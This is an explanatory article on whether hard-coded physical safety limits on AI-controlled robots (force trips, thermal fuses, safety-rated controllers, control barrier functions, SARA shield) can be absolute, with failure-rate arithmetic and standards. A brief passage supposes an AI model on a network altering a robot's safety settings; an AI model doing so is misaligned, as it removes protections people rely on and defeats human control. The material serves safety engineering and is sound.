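# Hard-Coded Safety Limits on Robot Actions and Whether They Can Be Absolute

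## What a hard limit on a robot is, and what "absolute" could mean

A hard limit on a robot is a fixed bound on a physical quantity, such as force, speed or temperature, that the robot's designers intend it never to exceed. Typical examples are the greatest force with which an arm may press on a person and the temperature at which a motor loses power. Such limits are older than AI-driven robots. Industrial standards set bounds on force and pressure for separate regions of the human body, according to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), and control theorists have a general way to write down any such bound. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines physical safety as keeping the robot and its environment out of an unsafe subset of physical states. All other states make up the safe set.

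For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote a robot's motions, or a controller for one task, and could check them against the limits beforehand. Neural networks now choose many of the motions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest VLA in November. General-purpose AI models can also direct a robot arm without training on robots. Nobody can list in advance everything such a system will try, so designers want some bounds that hold whatever the model does. Whether a bound can be absolute depends on what "absolute" means, and people use the word for at least three properties.

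### An arm that stops at 8 newtons

In *ForceHarness*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, to a Franka FR3 robot arm and gave it household and workshop tasks, including sorting three look-alike bottles by weight. The model takes seconds to make each decision, far too slow to steer a hand that is touching something. When the arm presses on a surface, the force climbs at 3 to 4 newtons (N) per second, so it could rise by about 10 N between decisions. The model therefore calls ready-made routines, such as "move the hand to this point", and ordinary code carries them out. In one logged call, the arm is setting down a bottle when the hand stops 4.5 mm short of its goal because the force has passed 8 N, roughly the weight of an 800-gram object.

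That stop depends on a chain of measurement. The arm has no force sensor at its wrist. It does produce estimates of the outside torque on each joint, and software works back from these to the single push at the hand that would best explain them. It then subtracts a zero point, the value it computes when nothing touches the hand:

F = −(w − b)

Here w is the push computed from the joints, b is the zero point, and the minus sign only sets the direction. The result, F, is a state estimate, which is a computed value for something the robot cannot observe perfectly. The 8 N is a threshold, the reading at which a check blocks an action or stops the robot. Such a stop is called a trip.

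A state estimate can be wrong because of noise or bias. Noise is random error that varies from reading to reading, and averaging reduces it. Sun and colleagues found that their force estimate jitters by only 0.03 to 0.05 N when the arm is at rest. But its zero point also shifts by a few newtons with the direction of approach, the friction in the joints and the angle of the wrist. This is bias, a constant or slowly changing error that no filter removes. The software resets the zero before each routine that starts with an empty hand, which helps, though the zero can drift again once the arm moves.

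If the estimate reads 2 N too low, a check set at 8 N trips only when the true force reaches 10 N. If 8 N is the real limit, every true force between 8 and 10 N is then a missed violation. If the estimate reads 2 N too high, the arm halts at a true force of 6 N, which is a false stop. Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but causes more false stops.

The 8 N limit is one of several in the system. It applies to free motion, when the hand should not be pressing on anything. For routines that require pressing, such as wiping a whiteboard, the model specifies a force, and the tool code caps it at 10 to 20 N depending on the tool and the task. Whatever the routine, a separate program on the arm's control computer ends the episode if the raw force reading reaches 25 N. The same program confines the hand to a box and limits its speed to 8 mm per second. The model cannot change any of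 these limits. Judged by the 25 N limit, the bottle stop was a false stop, but it did little harm because the bottle was presumably already on the table.

Another bound on force doesn't use force readings, so drift in the force estimate doesn't affect it. The arm's controller acts like a spring between the hand and a moving target position, so the force depends on how far the target is ahead of the hand, and the code limits that distance. On this arm, a distance of 8 mm produces at most about 8 N, and 25 mm at most about 18 N. The bound fails if the spring is stiffer than the engineers measured.

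### Where a limit can sit

The simplest way to set a limit is to write it as a sentence in an AI model's instructions. Researchers call a list of such sentences a robot constitution. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) lists limits that can be written this way, including maximum payload, joint torque, the space the robot may move in and its operating temperature. This method is weak for temperature, because the model has to judge heat from visual evidence such as steam or frost, and a thermostat does that job better. Written limits are more useful when there is no physical quantity to put a threshold on, as in Sinha and colleagues' example of a robot that must not serve peanuts to someone with an allergy.

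A limit can also sit in software between the AI model and the motors, as a check that compares each proposed action with fixed numbers. *CT-SAFR* (2026) describes such a check for robots that plan with a language model. It requires the robot to stay more than 1.5 m from an active worker and more than 0.8 m from a stationary one, and it also bounds joint angles, joint speeds and payload force. The check runs independently of the language model, so the model's faulty reasoning doesn't change these limits. But the check still depends on its inputs. If the system labels an active worker as stationary, the required distance drops from 1.5 m to 0.8 m, and the check can approve an action that brings the robot too close, even though it applies its rule correctly. The collision test also has a reported accuracy of 99.8%, or about two wrong answers in a thousand.

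The remaining place for a limit is a protective device that acts on the motors or their power supply without the AI, such as an emergency stop button or a thermal cut-out. To an observer, the stop it causes can look the same as one the AI model decides on. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a page on the company's safety work, describes models that stop when a person enters their operating area, and adds that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The two kinds of stop differ in how much evidence there is that they will work when someone needs them.

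AutoRT (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) is an early system that used all these places. Google DeepMind built it to gather training data. Over seven months, its robots, sometimes more than 20 at once, worked in four office buildings and attempted tasks that a language model proposed from a description of the scene. One person usually supervised three to five robots.

A written constitution barred the model from proposing certain tasks, including those involving people, animals or sharp objects. A language model then reviewed each proposal against the same rules before any robot moved. The lower-level limits were numerical. Each robot had to stay inside a bounding box and paused if the force it detected on its joints exceeded a threshold. Unlike the check in *CT-SAFR*, which judges an action in advance, this pause reacts to a force that already exists. A person could also disengage any robot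 immediately with a physical button, and a supervisor had to keep every robot in sight unless a barrier enclosed the workspace.

Ahn and colleagues' reason was that even a well-prompted model comes with "no guarantees on safety". In their sample of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsuitable, and the reviewing model caught 17 of them. The other 14 got past the written rules and were stopped only when the human operators who were to perform them by remote control turned them down.

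Later work has kept AutoRT's layered arrangement. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the report on the company's first VLA of that name, puts hard physical constraints such as workspace bounds and contact force in the lowest levels of the control software, and uses constitutions for hazards that nobody can list exhaustively. In the model card for a version that runs on the robot itself, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends a reasoning model to interpret situations, low-level controllers to handle force and collisions, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. Outside the company, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) defend modularity as a general principle in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, and propose separate modules for monitoring and intervention across the whole system.

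### Never traded, never overridden, never exceeded

A limit may be absolute in the sense that the robot never trades it against another aim. Designers often train a robot with a score that rewards success and subtracts a penalty for each violation, and under such a score a large enough reward pays for a violation. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026), on a bicycle robot that balances and jumps, describes a stricter method. The training episode ends at once if the motor current, a torque command or a wheel's speed passes its limit, so the robot cannot go on collecting reward after overloading a motor. (Even there, training starts with wider bounds and tightens them as the robot improves.)

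A robot that refuses to trade a safety limit for other goals can still break the limit. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), a test of language models in control of a wheeled robot, a model began to avoid stairs once the experimenters told it that it had wheels. On one occasion, a model tried to warn them about some stairs by driving closer to take a picture, and it went over the edge. It fell because it steered badly, not because it chose to go down the stairs for the sake of another goal, even if driving closer had already given up some safety for a better warning.

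A limit can also be absolute in the sense that the AI cannot override it. The force cap in *ForceHarness* meets this definition, because no request from the model raises it. Yet the peak force at the wrist exceeded the 25 N stop in 7 of 140 simulated episodes with GPT-6 Astra. Three of the seven happened during a scripted grasp before the model took over. Any stop of this kind allows some overshoot, because it acts only after the reading has crossed 25 N. The simulated controller updates every twentieth of a second. At its slow approach speed of 20 mm per second, the target moves 1 mm in that time. With a stiffness of about 3 N per millimetre, the force on a blocked hand can therefore grow by about 3 N between checks. On the real arm, bias also commonly puts the raw force curves off by 1 to 2 N, so a stop that trips at a reading of 25 N can trip at a true force of about 23 to 27 N.

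A limit can also be absolute in one of these senses but not the other. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoid robots, lists physical harm among its "non-negotiable boundaries", enforced partly through force and torque limits, but also calls for the AI system to learn and adapt its own guardrails over time. The AI might then be able to redraw a limit that it may never trade away. The two requests are compatible if the force limits stay fixed and the AI adapts only what lies within them, such as how slowly the robot moves near a person.

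In the most demanding sense of "absolute", the limit is never exceeded in the physical world. Whether the AI can trade away or override a limit depends largely on the design, so an engineer can mostly settle it by reading the code and the wiring. Whether the force on someone's hand ever passes a given number also depends on the sensors, the delay before the motors respond, and what the person does in the meantime. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* notes that guarantees built on contact-force limits are conditional on the models of contact and injury behind them. It lists ways active protection can fail, including lost observations, wrong predictions of human motion, delayed feedback, and a safety calculation that finds no acceptable action in time. Sinha and colleagues add that hardware limits how safe a robot can be, since it cannot avoid a hazard that its sensors do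 not register. A claim that a limit is never exceeded therefore always rests on assumptions, though a good design can make them few and easy to test.

Engineers and researchers hold four main views on how to make limits hold: use separate safety hardware, prove that each action is safe before it runs, have an AI model interpret written rules, or state the limits as probabilities. Many real systems combine these approaches. The views differ on whether the numbers in the limits mark the point at which harm begins, whether a robot can tell when it has reached a limit, whether stopping is itself safe, and whether a person or the AI can change the limit or switch it off.

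## The case for separate safety hardware

Machine-safety engineers assume that a machine's main controller will sometimes be wrong, because programs contain bugs, cables break and operators type in the wrong number. So they enforce the safety limit with a second system that monitors the machine and can cut its power whatever the main controller commands. They keep this system separate enough that a fault in the main controller cannot spread to it, and simple enough that they can work out what happens when each part fails. They can then calculate how often the second system will fail.

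The argument for separate safety hardware is nearly the same when an AI model is the main controller. Nobody can check a neural network part by part or calculate a comparable failure rate for it, but the separate safety system doesn't depend on either analysis. That system consists of safety functions, which are parts of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Engineers build each one to a rated reliability.

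The robot maker ABB built its SafeMove product on this principle. A safety-rated computer calculates the robot's position independently of the robot controller and checks that the sensor signals make sense. It reads the same sensors that the controller uses to steer the arm.

### A force trip, step by step

A collaborative arm is one that can work near people without a fence. Its force trip starts with torque, the turning force at each joint. Some arms measure torque with sensors in the joints. Others infer it from motor current, because a motor's torque is roughly proportional to the current through it. Friction in the gears makes the second method less precise. With either method, much of the torque goes into holding up and moving the arm itself, so software calculates that share and subtracts it:

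external torque = measured torque − torque needed to hold and move the arm

The remainder should come from contact with something outside the robot, and the software converts it into a force at the tool.

A single broken sensor or chip could make this calculation fail, so designers duplicate parts of the chain. *Robot and method for monitoring the torque on such a robot*, a patent by Bischoff, Heinze and colleagues (2014), describes an arm that detects joint torque redundantly. *Safety system for industrial robot*, a patent from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of collaborative arms, describes a joint with two position sensors, one on the motor's side of the gear and one on the arm's side. If their readings differ, a sensor or the gear may have failed.

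In a full two-channel design, two processors each calculate the force, F₁ and F₂, and compare it with the threshold T. They also compare their results with each other, allowing a small difference d:

stop if F₁ > T, or F₂ > T, or |F₁ − F₂| > d

Under this rule, a single fault tends to cause a false stop rather than a missed violation. If one channel sticks at zero, the fault may go unnoticed while nothing touches the arm, but the other channel still trips when the arm presses on someone.

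The rule doesn't help with an error that both channels share. If an installer enters a tool weight that is 2 kg too low, both channels can register the extra weight as a downward pull of about 20 N. When the arm then presses down on a hand, that false pull cancels the first 20 N of the real force, and both channels give the same wrong reading.

To stop the arm, the safety system withdraws a signal instead of sending one. On Universal Robots' arms, 24 volts on a safety line means "carry on" and a low voltage means "stop", so a cut wire also stops the robot. Each of the two channels has its own line. When a force limit trips, the system removes motor power at once, which engineers call a category 0 stop. (In a category 1 stop the motors first brake the arm under control and then lose power. In category 2 they keep power afterwards.)

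The brakes then hold the joints. Robot brakes commonly use a spring to grip and an electromagnet to release, so they close when the power fails. They can wear out, and SafeMove includes an automatic procedure that tests them periodically. The Franka Research 3, the arm that Sun and colleagues connected to GPT-6 Astra, has locking bolts for the same purpose. Franka Robotics' *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3* (2026) warns that the arm drops a few centimetres before the bolts catch, which could injure a hand underneath.

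An AI model that drives such an arm sends its commands to the ordinary controller, and if the installer has wired the arm correctly, none of them reach the safety system. Universal Robots warns installers never to route safety signals through an ordinary programmable controller, because that controller could then override a stop. A person with the password can still raise the threshold.

### What one manufacturer publishes

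Universal Robots' *UR10 User Manual* (2015) gives worst-case figures for how tightly such a system holds a limit on an arm that carries up to 10 kg. Accuracy here means how far the system's reading may be from the true value.

| Limited quantity | Accuracy | Detection time | Time to remove power | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint position | 1.15° | 100 ms | 1,000 ms | 1,100 ms |
| Joint speed | 1.15° per second | 250 ms | 1,000 ms | 1,250 ms |
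| Tool position | 20 mm | 100 ms | 1,000 ms | 1,100 ms |
| Tool orientation | 1.15° | 100 ms | 1,000 ms | 1,100 ms |
| Tool speed | 50 mm per second | 250 ms | 1,000 ms | 1,250 ms |
| Tool force | 25 N | 250 ms | 1,000 ms | 1,250 ms |
| Arm momentum | 3 kg m/s | 250 ms | 1,000 ms | 1,250 ms |
| Power | 10 W | 250 ms | 1,000 ms | 1,250 ms |

If an installer sets the force threshold at 150 N and the reading is accurate to within 25 N, the true force may reach 175 N before the reading crosses the threshold. The system may then need another quarter of a second to register the crossing. To keep the true force below 150 N, the installer must therefore set the threshold at 125 N or less, and lower still to allow for the delay. The gap between the threshold and the hard limit is called a guard band.

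The delay matters most when the arm is moving fast. At 250 mm per second, a tool that did not slow down would travel about 62 mm in the detection time, more than the thickness of most wrists. For this reason DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body, advises that a force trip normally needs safety-rated speed monitoring as well. Universal Robots offers the force limit for clamping and a momentum limit for impacts, which may be over before a force trip can act.

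Real stops usually take less time than the worst case in the table. The worst case includes the time for the arm's 48-volt supply to fall below 7.3 volts. Universal Robots measured category 0 stops with the UR10 fully stretched out, at full speed and carrying its maximum load. The shoulder stopped in 240 ms and the elbow in 280 ms. The base joint took 750 ms and turned through 0.98 radians, about 56 degrees, so a point one metre from the base moved almost a metre after the stop began.

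A lower speed limit shortens the stop. For a smaller arm, Universal Robots' *UR5 User Manual* (2020) lists a maximum stopping time of 650 ms with a tool speed limit of 3 m per second and 450 ms with a limit of 1 m per second, measured until the brakes engage.

The force limit also has two weak spots that come from the arm's geometry. The force that a joint can exert is its torque divided by the lever arm, which is the perpendicular distance from the joint to the line along which the force acts:

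force = torque ÷ lever arm

A torque of 50 newton-metres produces a force of 100 N with a lever arm of half a metre, but 500 N with one of 10 cm. On the UR10, the lever arm becomes short when the tool moves sideways within 300 mm of the base. Force also rises when the arm is nearly straight and pushes outwards, like a straightening knee. Universal Robots lists both cases as exceptions to the force limit and suggests clearing obstacles from those areas or using position limits to keep the arm out of them.

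The trip seldom acts in normal use because ordinary control software slows the arm as it nears a limit, and this makes the trip awkward to check. Universal Robots' *Safety Function (SF) Descriptions* (2018) tells installers to try to drive the robot to a limit and to count the limit as validated if they can't reach it. This test confirms that the software and the safety system together keep the arm within the limit, but not that the safety system can stop the arm by itself.

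Some arms also have no rated force limit. Franka Robotics' current list of safety functions for the Research 3 covers position, speed and standstill, but not force. Sun and colleagues' 25 N software stop had no published failure rate, so a machine-safety engineer would not count it as a safety function.

The gripper is another gap. Universal Robots warns in *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* that its safety system does not protect the tool on the end of the arm, so a limit on how hard the arm pushes does not limit how hard the gripper squeezes.

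### Limits on temperature

The simplest temperature limit is a thermal fuse. In one common design, a small solid pellet holds down a spring. When the pellet melts, the spring pulls two contacts apart and the current stops. In other designs, the current passes through a piece of alloy that melts. Either way, someone has to replace the fuse before the circuit works again, so designers use it for rare events that call for a repair anyway.

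A thermal switch can be reused. It often contains a strip or shallow dome of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts when heated. At a set temperature, the metal bends or snaps into another shape and opens the contacts, then returns to its original shape when it cools. For a machine that could hurt someone by restarting unexpectedly, designers can choose a version that stays open until a person presses a button.

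Software can also estimate the temperature of a motor's windings, the coils of copper wire that carry its current, without a sensor inside them. A simple model treats the winding as one lump of material that gains heat from the current and loses heat to its surroundings:

C × (rate of change of T) = I²R − (T − Tₐ) / H

T is the winding temperature and Tₐ is the surrounding air temperature. I is the current and R is the winding's electrical resistance, so I²R is the heat produced each second. C is the heat needed to warm the winding by one degree, and H measures how well the motor's casing holds heat in.

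A motor with a resistance of 0.5 ohms and a current of 6 amperes produces 18 watts of heat. If H is 4 °C per watt, the winding settles 72 °C above the air temperature. Software that assumes the air is at 25 °C calculates a winding temperature of 97 °C. In a workshop at 45 °C, the winding would be at 117 °C or more, since copper's resistance also rises as it warms. The software may also restart after a power cut with no record of how hot the motor already was. Unlike a fuse, however, a model can predict overheating and reduce the current before anything has to stop.

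The fuse comes closest of these devices to an absolute limit. Heat from excess current breaks the circuit directly, so the fuse needs no estimate, code, power supply or setting. It therefore has no software bugs and cannot receive commands from an AI model.

Even so, makers typically let a fuse open anywhere within about 10 °C below its marked temperature. The fuse also lags, because its pellet has to warm up before it melts. If the surroundings heat steadily, the pellet's temperature trails theirs by roughly the heating rate times the fuse's response time. At 1 °C per second and a response time of 20 seconds, the surroundings are about 20 °C hotter than the pellet when it melts.

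A fuse also responds only to the temperature where it sits. One on a shoulder motor does nothing about a hot gripper, and after the fuse opens, heat already stored in the motor can keep warming the outer surface. Testing a one-shot fuse destroys it, so confidence in each one comes from tests on others of the same type.

Fuses and winding models mainly protect motors and prevent fires, but a limit that protects people who touch the robot has to apply to its surface temperature. Franka Robotics warns that the Research 3's surface can become too hot to touch when the surrounding air is above 30 °C, yet the robot's list of safety functions includes no temperature limit. The company leaves protection to whoever installs the robot and suggests cooling-down periods, marks on the hottest spots and keeping people away. These measures rely on people following procedures, which separate safety hardware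 is meant to make unnecessary.

### What a failure rate means

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The grade depends largely on the hourly probability of a dangerous failure, meaning one that would prevent the function from working when needed. Level d, which Universal Robots and Franka Robotics both give for their main safety functions, corresponds to a probability between one in ten million and one in a million per hour.

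For the force limit on its older arms, Universal Robots gives 3.15 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 3.2 million hours. An arm that works 4,000 hours a year would take about 800 years to run that long. For a fleet of 10,000 such arms, the expected number is

10,000 arms × 4,000 hours × 3.15 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 12.6 dangerous failures a year

If an annual check finds every failure, each lasts six months on average, so about six of the 10,000 arms are working without a force limit at any given time. Nobody is hurt unless one of those six also presses too hard on someone. At the rate Franka Robotics gives for most of its safety functions, 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, the fleet would have about two dangerous failures a year.

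The grade also depends on how engineers build the circuit. Universal Robots' older force limit belongs to category 2, even though the safety controller has two processors. In this category, the machine tests the function at intervals, and a fault between tests can disable it. Current models belong to category 3, in which no single fault may disable the function, and Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists their failure rate as below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. Franka Robotics' function for cutting power to the gripper has a low failure rate, 6.2 × 10⁻⁸, but reaches only level b because its circuit belongs to the most basic category.

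Published failure rates also depend on judgement. Engineers may leave out a fault if they can justify treating it as impossible, a step called fault exclusion. Universal Robots does this for the contacts in its emergency stop button. The published rate for one of its two emergency stop functions is 4.38 × 10⁻⁸; without the exclusion it would be 1.60 × 10⁻⁷, almost four times as high. *Safety characteristics*, a data sheet from the German drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, lists a failure probability of 0 "(fault exclusion)" for the function that cuts a motor's torque. According to the same sheet, users should replace the component after 20 years.

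The rate covers only random hardware failures. It excludes limits that someone set too high. It also excludes the 25 N accuracy in the UR10's table, which means an arm can press harder than the limit shown on its screen even when its force limit works as rated.

The failure rates of the devices in a safety chain add up, so Universal Robots tells installers who connect an outside device, such as a door switch, to add its failure rate to the robot's own. For a camera that uses a neural network to recognise people, the installer usually has no failure rate to add. The camera may still prevent injuries, but the installer cannot then claim a safety rating for the whole chain from camera to brake.

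### The 2025 robot standard

In February 2025, the main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, received its first major revision since 2011, after nearly eight years of work, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the workplace around it. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2011 version of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, that the new one requires more than 20, and that every manufacturer now has gaps to close. Universal Robots already listed 16 safety functions in 2018, so at least one company had gone well beyond the old minimum.

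The revision also divides robots into two classes. The old rules applied equally to industrial robots of every size, according to the compliance firm IBF Solutions. Class I now covers very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, which face simpler requirements. All others fall into Class II. Only Class II robots need safety-rated speed monitoring when a person steers them by hand control at reduced speed, according to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA.

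Freda and Pera (2025), of the Italian workplace insurance institute INAIL, explain that a robot's class depends on the most its arm can do without any safety function restraining it. A manufacturer therefore cannot get a strong arm into Class I by adding a force trip. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American standards institute ANSI, notes that the standard includes a test for measuring this maximum force. Weak motors limit force much as a fuse limits temperature, with no sensor, estimate or code. But an arm too weak to hurt anyone cannot do many of the jobs people want robots to do.

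The claim that the AI cannot reach the safety system also depends on cybersecurity. If a computer can change the safety settings over a network, an AI model running on that network might be able to change them too, however well the safety wiring is separated.

### Tolerable risk

Standards bodies do not promise that a safety function will always work. An earlier edition of Guide 51, ISO/IEC's guide for people who write safety standards, stated that "there can be no absolute safety" (ISO/IEC, 1990). The 2014 edition, *Safety aspects*, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level accepted "in a given context based on the current values of society". It describes the public's idea of "safe", protection from all hazards, as a misunderstanding. It also recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", so that nobody reads the name as a guarantee.

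Guide 51 also ranks the ways to reduce risk. Designers should first remove the hazard through the design itself, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on instructions to users. Guide 51 gives this order because even well-designed protective devices "can fail or be violated". A weak arm is part of the design itself, while a force trip is a protective device, so the machine-safety engineers' own guidance treats the force trip as a fallback for hazards that designers cannot reasonably remove.

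Separate hardware does best on the second of the three meanings of "absolute", that the AI cannot override the limit. It also does well on the first, because a force trip stops the robot no matter how much it would gain by pressing harder. On the third, that the limit is never exceeded, it offers a published failure rate, a stated accuracy and a stopping time rather than a guarantee. Engineers who have to decide whether a robot may work beside people will find those figures more useful than a guarantee, because they can use them in calculations and to compare machines.

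The case is weaker for robots that choose their own tasks. A safety rating describes how reliably the robot enforces a limit, but someone still has to decide which limit is right for the job. Universal Robots restricts collaborative use to applications where a risk assessment that includes the tool, the workpiece and nearby obstacles has found no significant hazard. An installer can make that assessment for an arm that packs the same boxes every day. With a general-purpose AI model in control, the workpiece might be a sponge one minute and a kitchen knife the next. A force that is harmless from a blunt, padded gripper can drive a blade through skin, and a safety system that measures only force and motion cannot distinguish a knife from a sponge.

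## The case for proving each action safe before it runs

Control theorists and researchers in formal methods (the branch of computer science that proves what programs and machines can and cannot do) want to prevent excessive force instead of reacting to it. They build a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. When the AI proposes an action, software called a safety filter uses the model to work out where the action would lead, and allows it only if it provably keeps the robot in the safe set. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest action that passes, or stops the robot.

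Like separate safety hardware, a filter works without anyone understanding the neural network in front of it. The proof covers only the actions that leave the filter, so engineers can replace the network without a new proof. Unlike a force trip, a filter can apply different limits to a padded gripper and a knife, as long as it receives data on which one the robot is using.

### A speed limit that tightens near the boundary

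One common kind of filter uses a control barrier function. This is a formula, h(x), that gives a number for every state x of the robot and its surroundings. Designers choose it so that the number is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside:

safe set = all states x with h(x) ≥ 0

For a limit on force, h can simply be the remaining margin, which is the limit minus the present force.

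Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays inside such a set exactly when h is not falling at the boundary. That condition puts no restriction on the robot until it is already at the limit. Some later researchers required that h never fall anywhere, which is far too strict. A robot pressing with 50 N could then never press with 60 N, even under a limit of 140 N. The modern condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

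rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The rate constant α sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin, h. The robot can move fast when it is far from the limit, but the permitted rate of approach shrinks with h and is zero at h = 0. Even if the robot always approaches as fast as the condition allows, the margin shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero.

Ames and colleagues prove that any reasonably smooth controller that obeys this condition keeps the system in the safe set. They also prove, conversely, that if some controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded safe set, then h is a control barrier function on that set, so in that sense the condition is no stricter than safety requires.

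The filter then looks for the permitted action closest to the one that the AI proposed:

choose u to minimise ½‖u − u_AI‖², subject to: rate of change of h under u ≥ −α × h

Here u_AI is the proposed action and u is the action the filter sends to the motors. If the proposed action already meets the condition, it is itself the closest permitted action, so the filter passes it on unchanged.

### A sound proof with the wrong stiffness

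Suppose an arm is pressing on someone's hand with 100 N and must never exceed 140 N. The margin h is 40 N. The engineers have assumed that the contact behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 10 N per millimetre, so an arm that advances at v millimetres per second raises the force by 10v newtons per second. With a rate constant of 5 per second, the condition becomes

10 × v ≤ 5 × 40, so v ≤ 20 mm/s

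If the AI commands 50 mm/s, the filter sends 20 mm/s instead. If the filter updates the command every 50 milliseconds, the arm advances 1 mm before the next update and the force rises to 110 N. The margin is now 30 N, so the next permitted speed is 15 mm/s, and the force keeps rising towards 140 N without passing it.

Now suppose that the soft tissue is fully compressed and the arm is pressing against bone, with a true stiffness of 60 N per millimetre. The filter still calculates a speed of 20 mm/s. The arm again advances 1 mm before the next command, but this time the force rises by 60 N, to 160 N. The proof is correct for the assumed stiffness of 10 N per millimetre, but the actual stiffness is six times as high.

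The wrong stiffness could not have caused this violation alone. Dawson, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Barrier functions enable safety-conscious force-feedback control*, proved that a barrier on a spring-like contact force works without any knowledge of the stiffness, as long as it is positive. In the example, the error makes the force rise six times faster than the engineers intended, which has the same effect as raising the rate constant from 5 to 30 per second. A margin that shrinks at that rate still never reaches zero, if the filter corrects the speed continuously. But this filter leaves the arm alone for 50 milliseconds at a time, at a speed that was right only at the start. The fraction of the margin that the arm uses up between two commands is

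(true stiffness ÷ assumed stiffness) × α × time between commands = 6 × 5 × 0.05 = 1.5

Any result above 1 means the force overshoots the limit, so this filter could handle a true stiffness of up to 40 N per millimetre. Dawson and colleagues ran theirs 30 times a second. At that rate the fraction is exactly 1, and the force in the example would just reach 140 N.

After the overshoot, h is −20 N, and the condition requires the arm to retreat at 10 mm/s or more. One command later, the force is down to 130 N. Ames and colleagues count this recovery as a practical advantage of the method, since "noise and modeling errors might force the system to leave this set". *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a relaxed version of the safe set. Staying inside the relaxed set is good enough for a robot that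 strays a centimetre outside its workspace, but less reassuring for a person whose hand has just taken a force of 160 N.

Engineers can protect against the error by assuming the stiffest contact they expect. Using 60 N per millimetre in the formula lowers the permitted speed at 100 N from 20 mm/s to 3.3 mm/s. The arm is then safe against bone but slower than it needs to be against foam.

Stiffness matters even more when the filter turns a force limit into a limit on position. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does this for a flexible arm. The method represents the surroundings as flat faces, each with uniform properties, and calculates how far the arm's tip can push into a face before the force reaches its maximum. That depth becomes the boundary of the safe set. If a face is a spring six times stiffer than the engineers assumed,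 a tip at the permitted depth presses with six times the intended force, and a faster computer makes no difference. (A real soft arm might bend before it could press that hard.)

Dawson and colleagues tested their force barrier on a two-armed TIAGo robot, with a limit of 25 N. They hung a bag weighing 20 N from its hand, and the arm held its position. When they added another 5 N, the arm lowered the bag. The arm sagged under the first 20 N when it used a conventional controller that imitates a spring, although they had tuned that controller to be as stiff as they could.

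Lowering the bag did not reduce the force, however, because a hanging bag weighs the same at any height. The theorem's assumption that every contact acts as a spring did not hold here. The robot's response was sensible, but the force fell only when the bag reached the floor.

*Guarding Force* (2024) develops a similar barrier for a robot arm, with separate upper limits on force and torque for each axis. Its guarantee likewise covers any command that satisfies the barrier condition, regardless of what produced the command.

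### Always keeping a way to stop

To enforce a limit on distance, a robot has to look ahead, because a fast-moving arm can be well clear of a person and still be unable to brake in time. Some researchers therefore have the robot check before every movement that it will still be able to stop safely afterwards.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) describe a filter of this kind, SARA shield, in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. In each control cycle, about 167 times a second on their robot, SARA shield plans the next short movement, adds a complete braking manoeuvre to the end, and checks the two together. The robot makes the movement only if this check passes. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe, and every movement it makes comes with a verified stop, so by induction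 it always has one available.

The check uses reachability analysis, which computes everywhere something could get to in a given time. For the person, the shield starts from the measured position, allows for measurement error and delay, and assumes that every part of the body can move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s. If the manoeuvre takes 0.3 seconds, a hand could be anywhere within 48 cm, plus the measurement error. The shield also computes the region that each part of the robot could reach. If none of the robot's regions overlaps with any of the person's, the two cannot touch.

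An earlier version of SARA shield approved only movements that ruled out contact. SARA shield now also approves movements that might end in contact, as long as the robot's kinetic energy would be low enough. The energy limit depends on the body part, the tool's shape, and whether the person could be trapped. For a hand hit by something blunt, the limit is 0.49 joules. For a hand hit by a sharp edge, it is 0.375 joules if the hand is free to move away and 0.02 joules if the robot could clamp it. If the robot's moving part has an effective mass of 4.3 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10 m/s.

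To use the higher limits, the shield has to prove that the robot arm cannot trap the person. One way is to show that the gap between each part of the arm and the nearest table or wall stays wider than the body part that could be caught there. Another is to show that every point on that part of the arm is moving away from the surface.

This distinction saves a lot of time. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and then simulated a robot arm working among them. With the shield and a blunt tool, the arm covered 92.6% of the path it would have covered at full speed with no protection. It covered 59.2% with a method that also verified its stops but allowed no contact, and 6.8% with one that stopped it whenever a person came within a fixed distance. Proving actions safe doesn't have to make a robot uselessly slow, though this robot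 is fast partly because it is sometimes allowed to touch people.

To test the shield's limits, the researchers made a real robot arm collide with a certified force-measuring device. They tested four tool shapes with the device's settings for five body parts, running five collisions for each combination. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. But the researchers entered the position of the simulated body part manually, so the shield had the contact location in advance. The results therefore support the shield's energy calculations but are not evidence that a camera would have located the body part.

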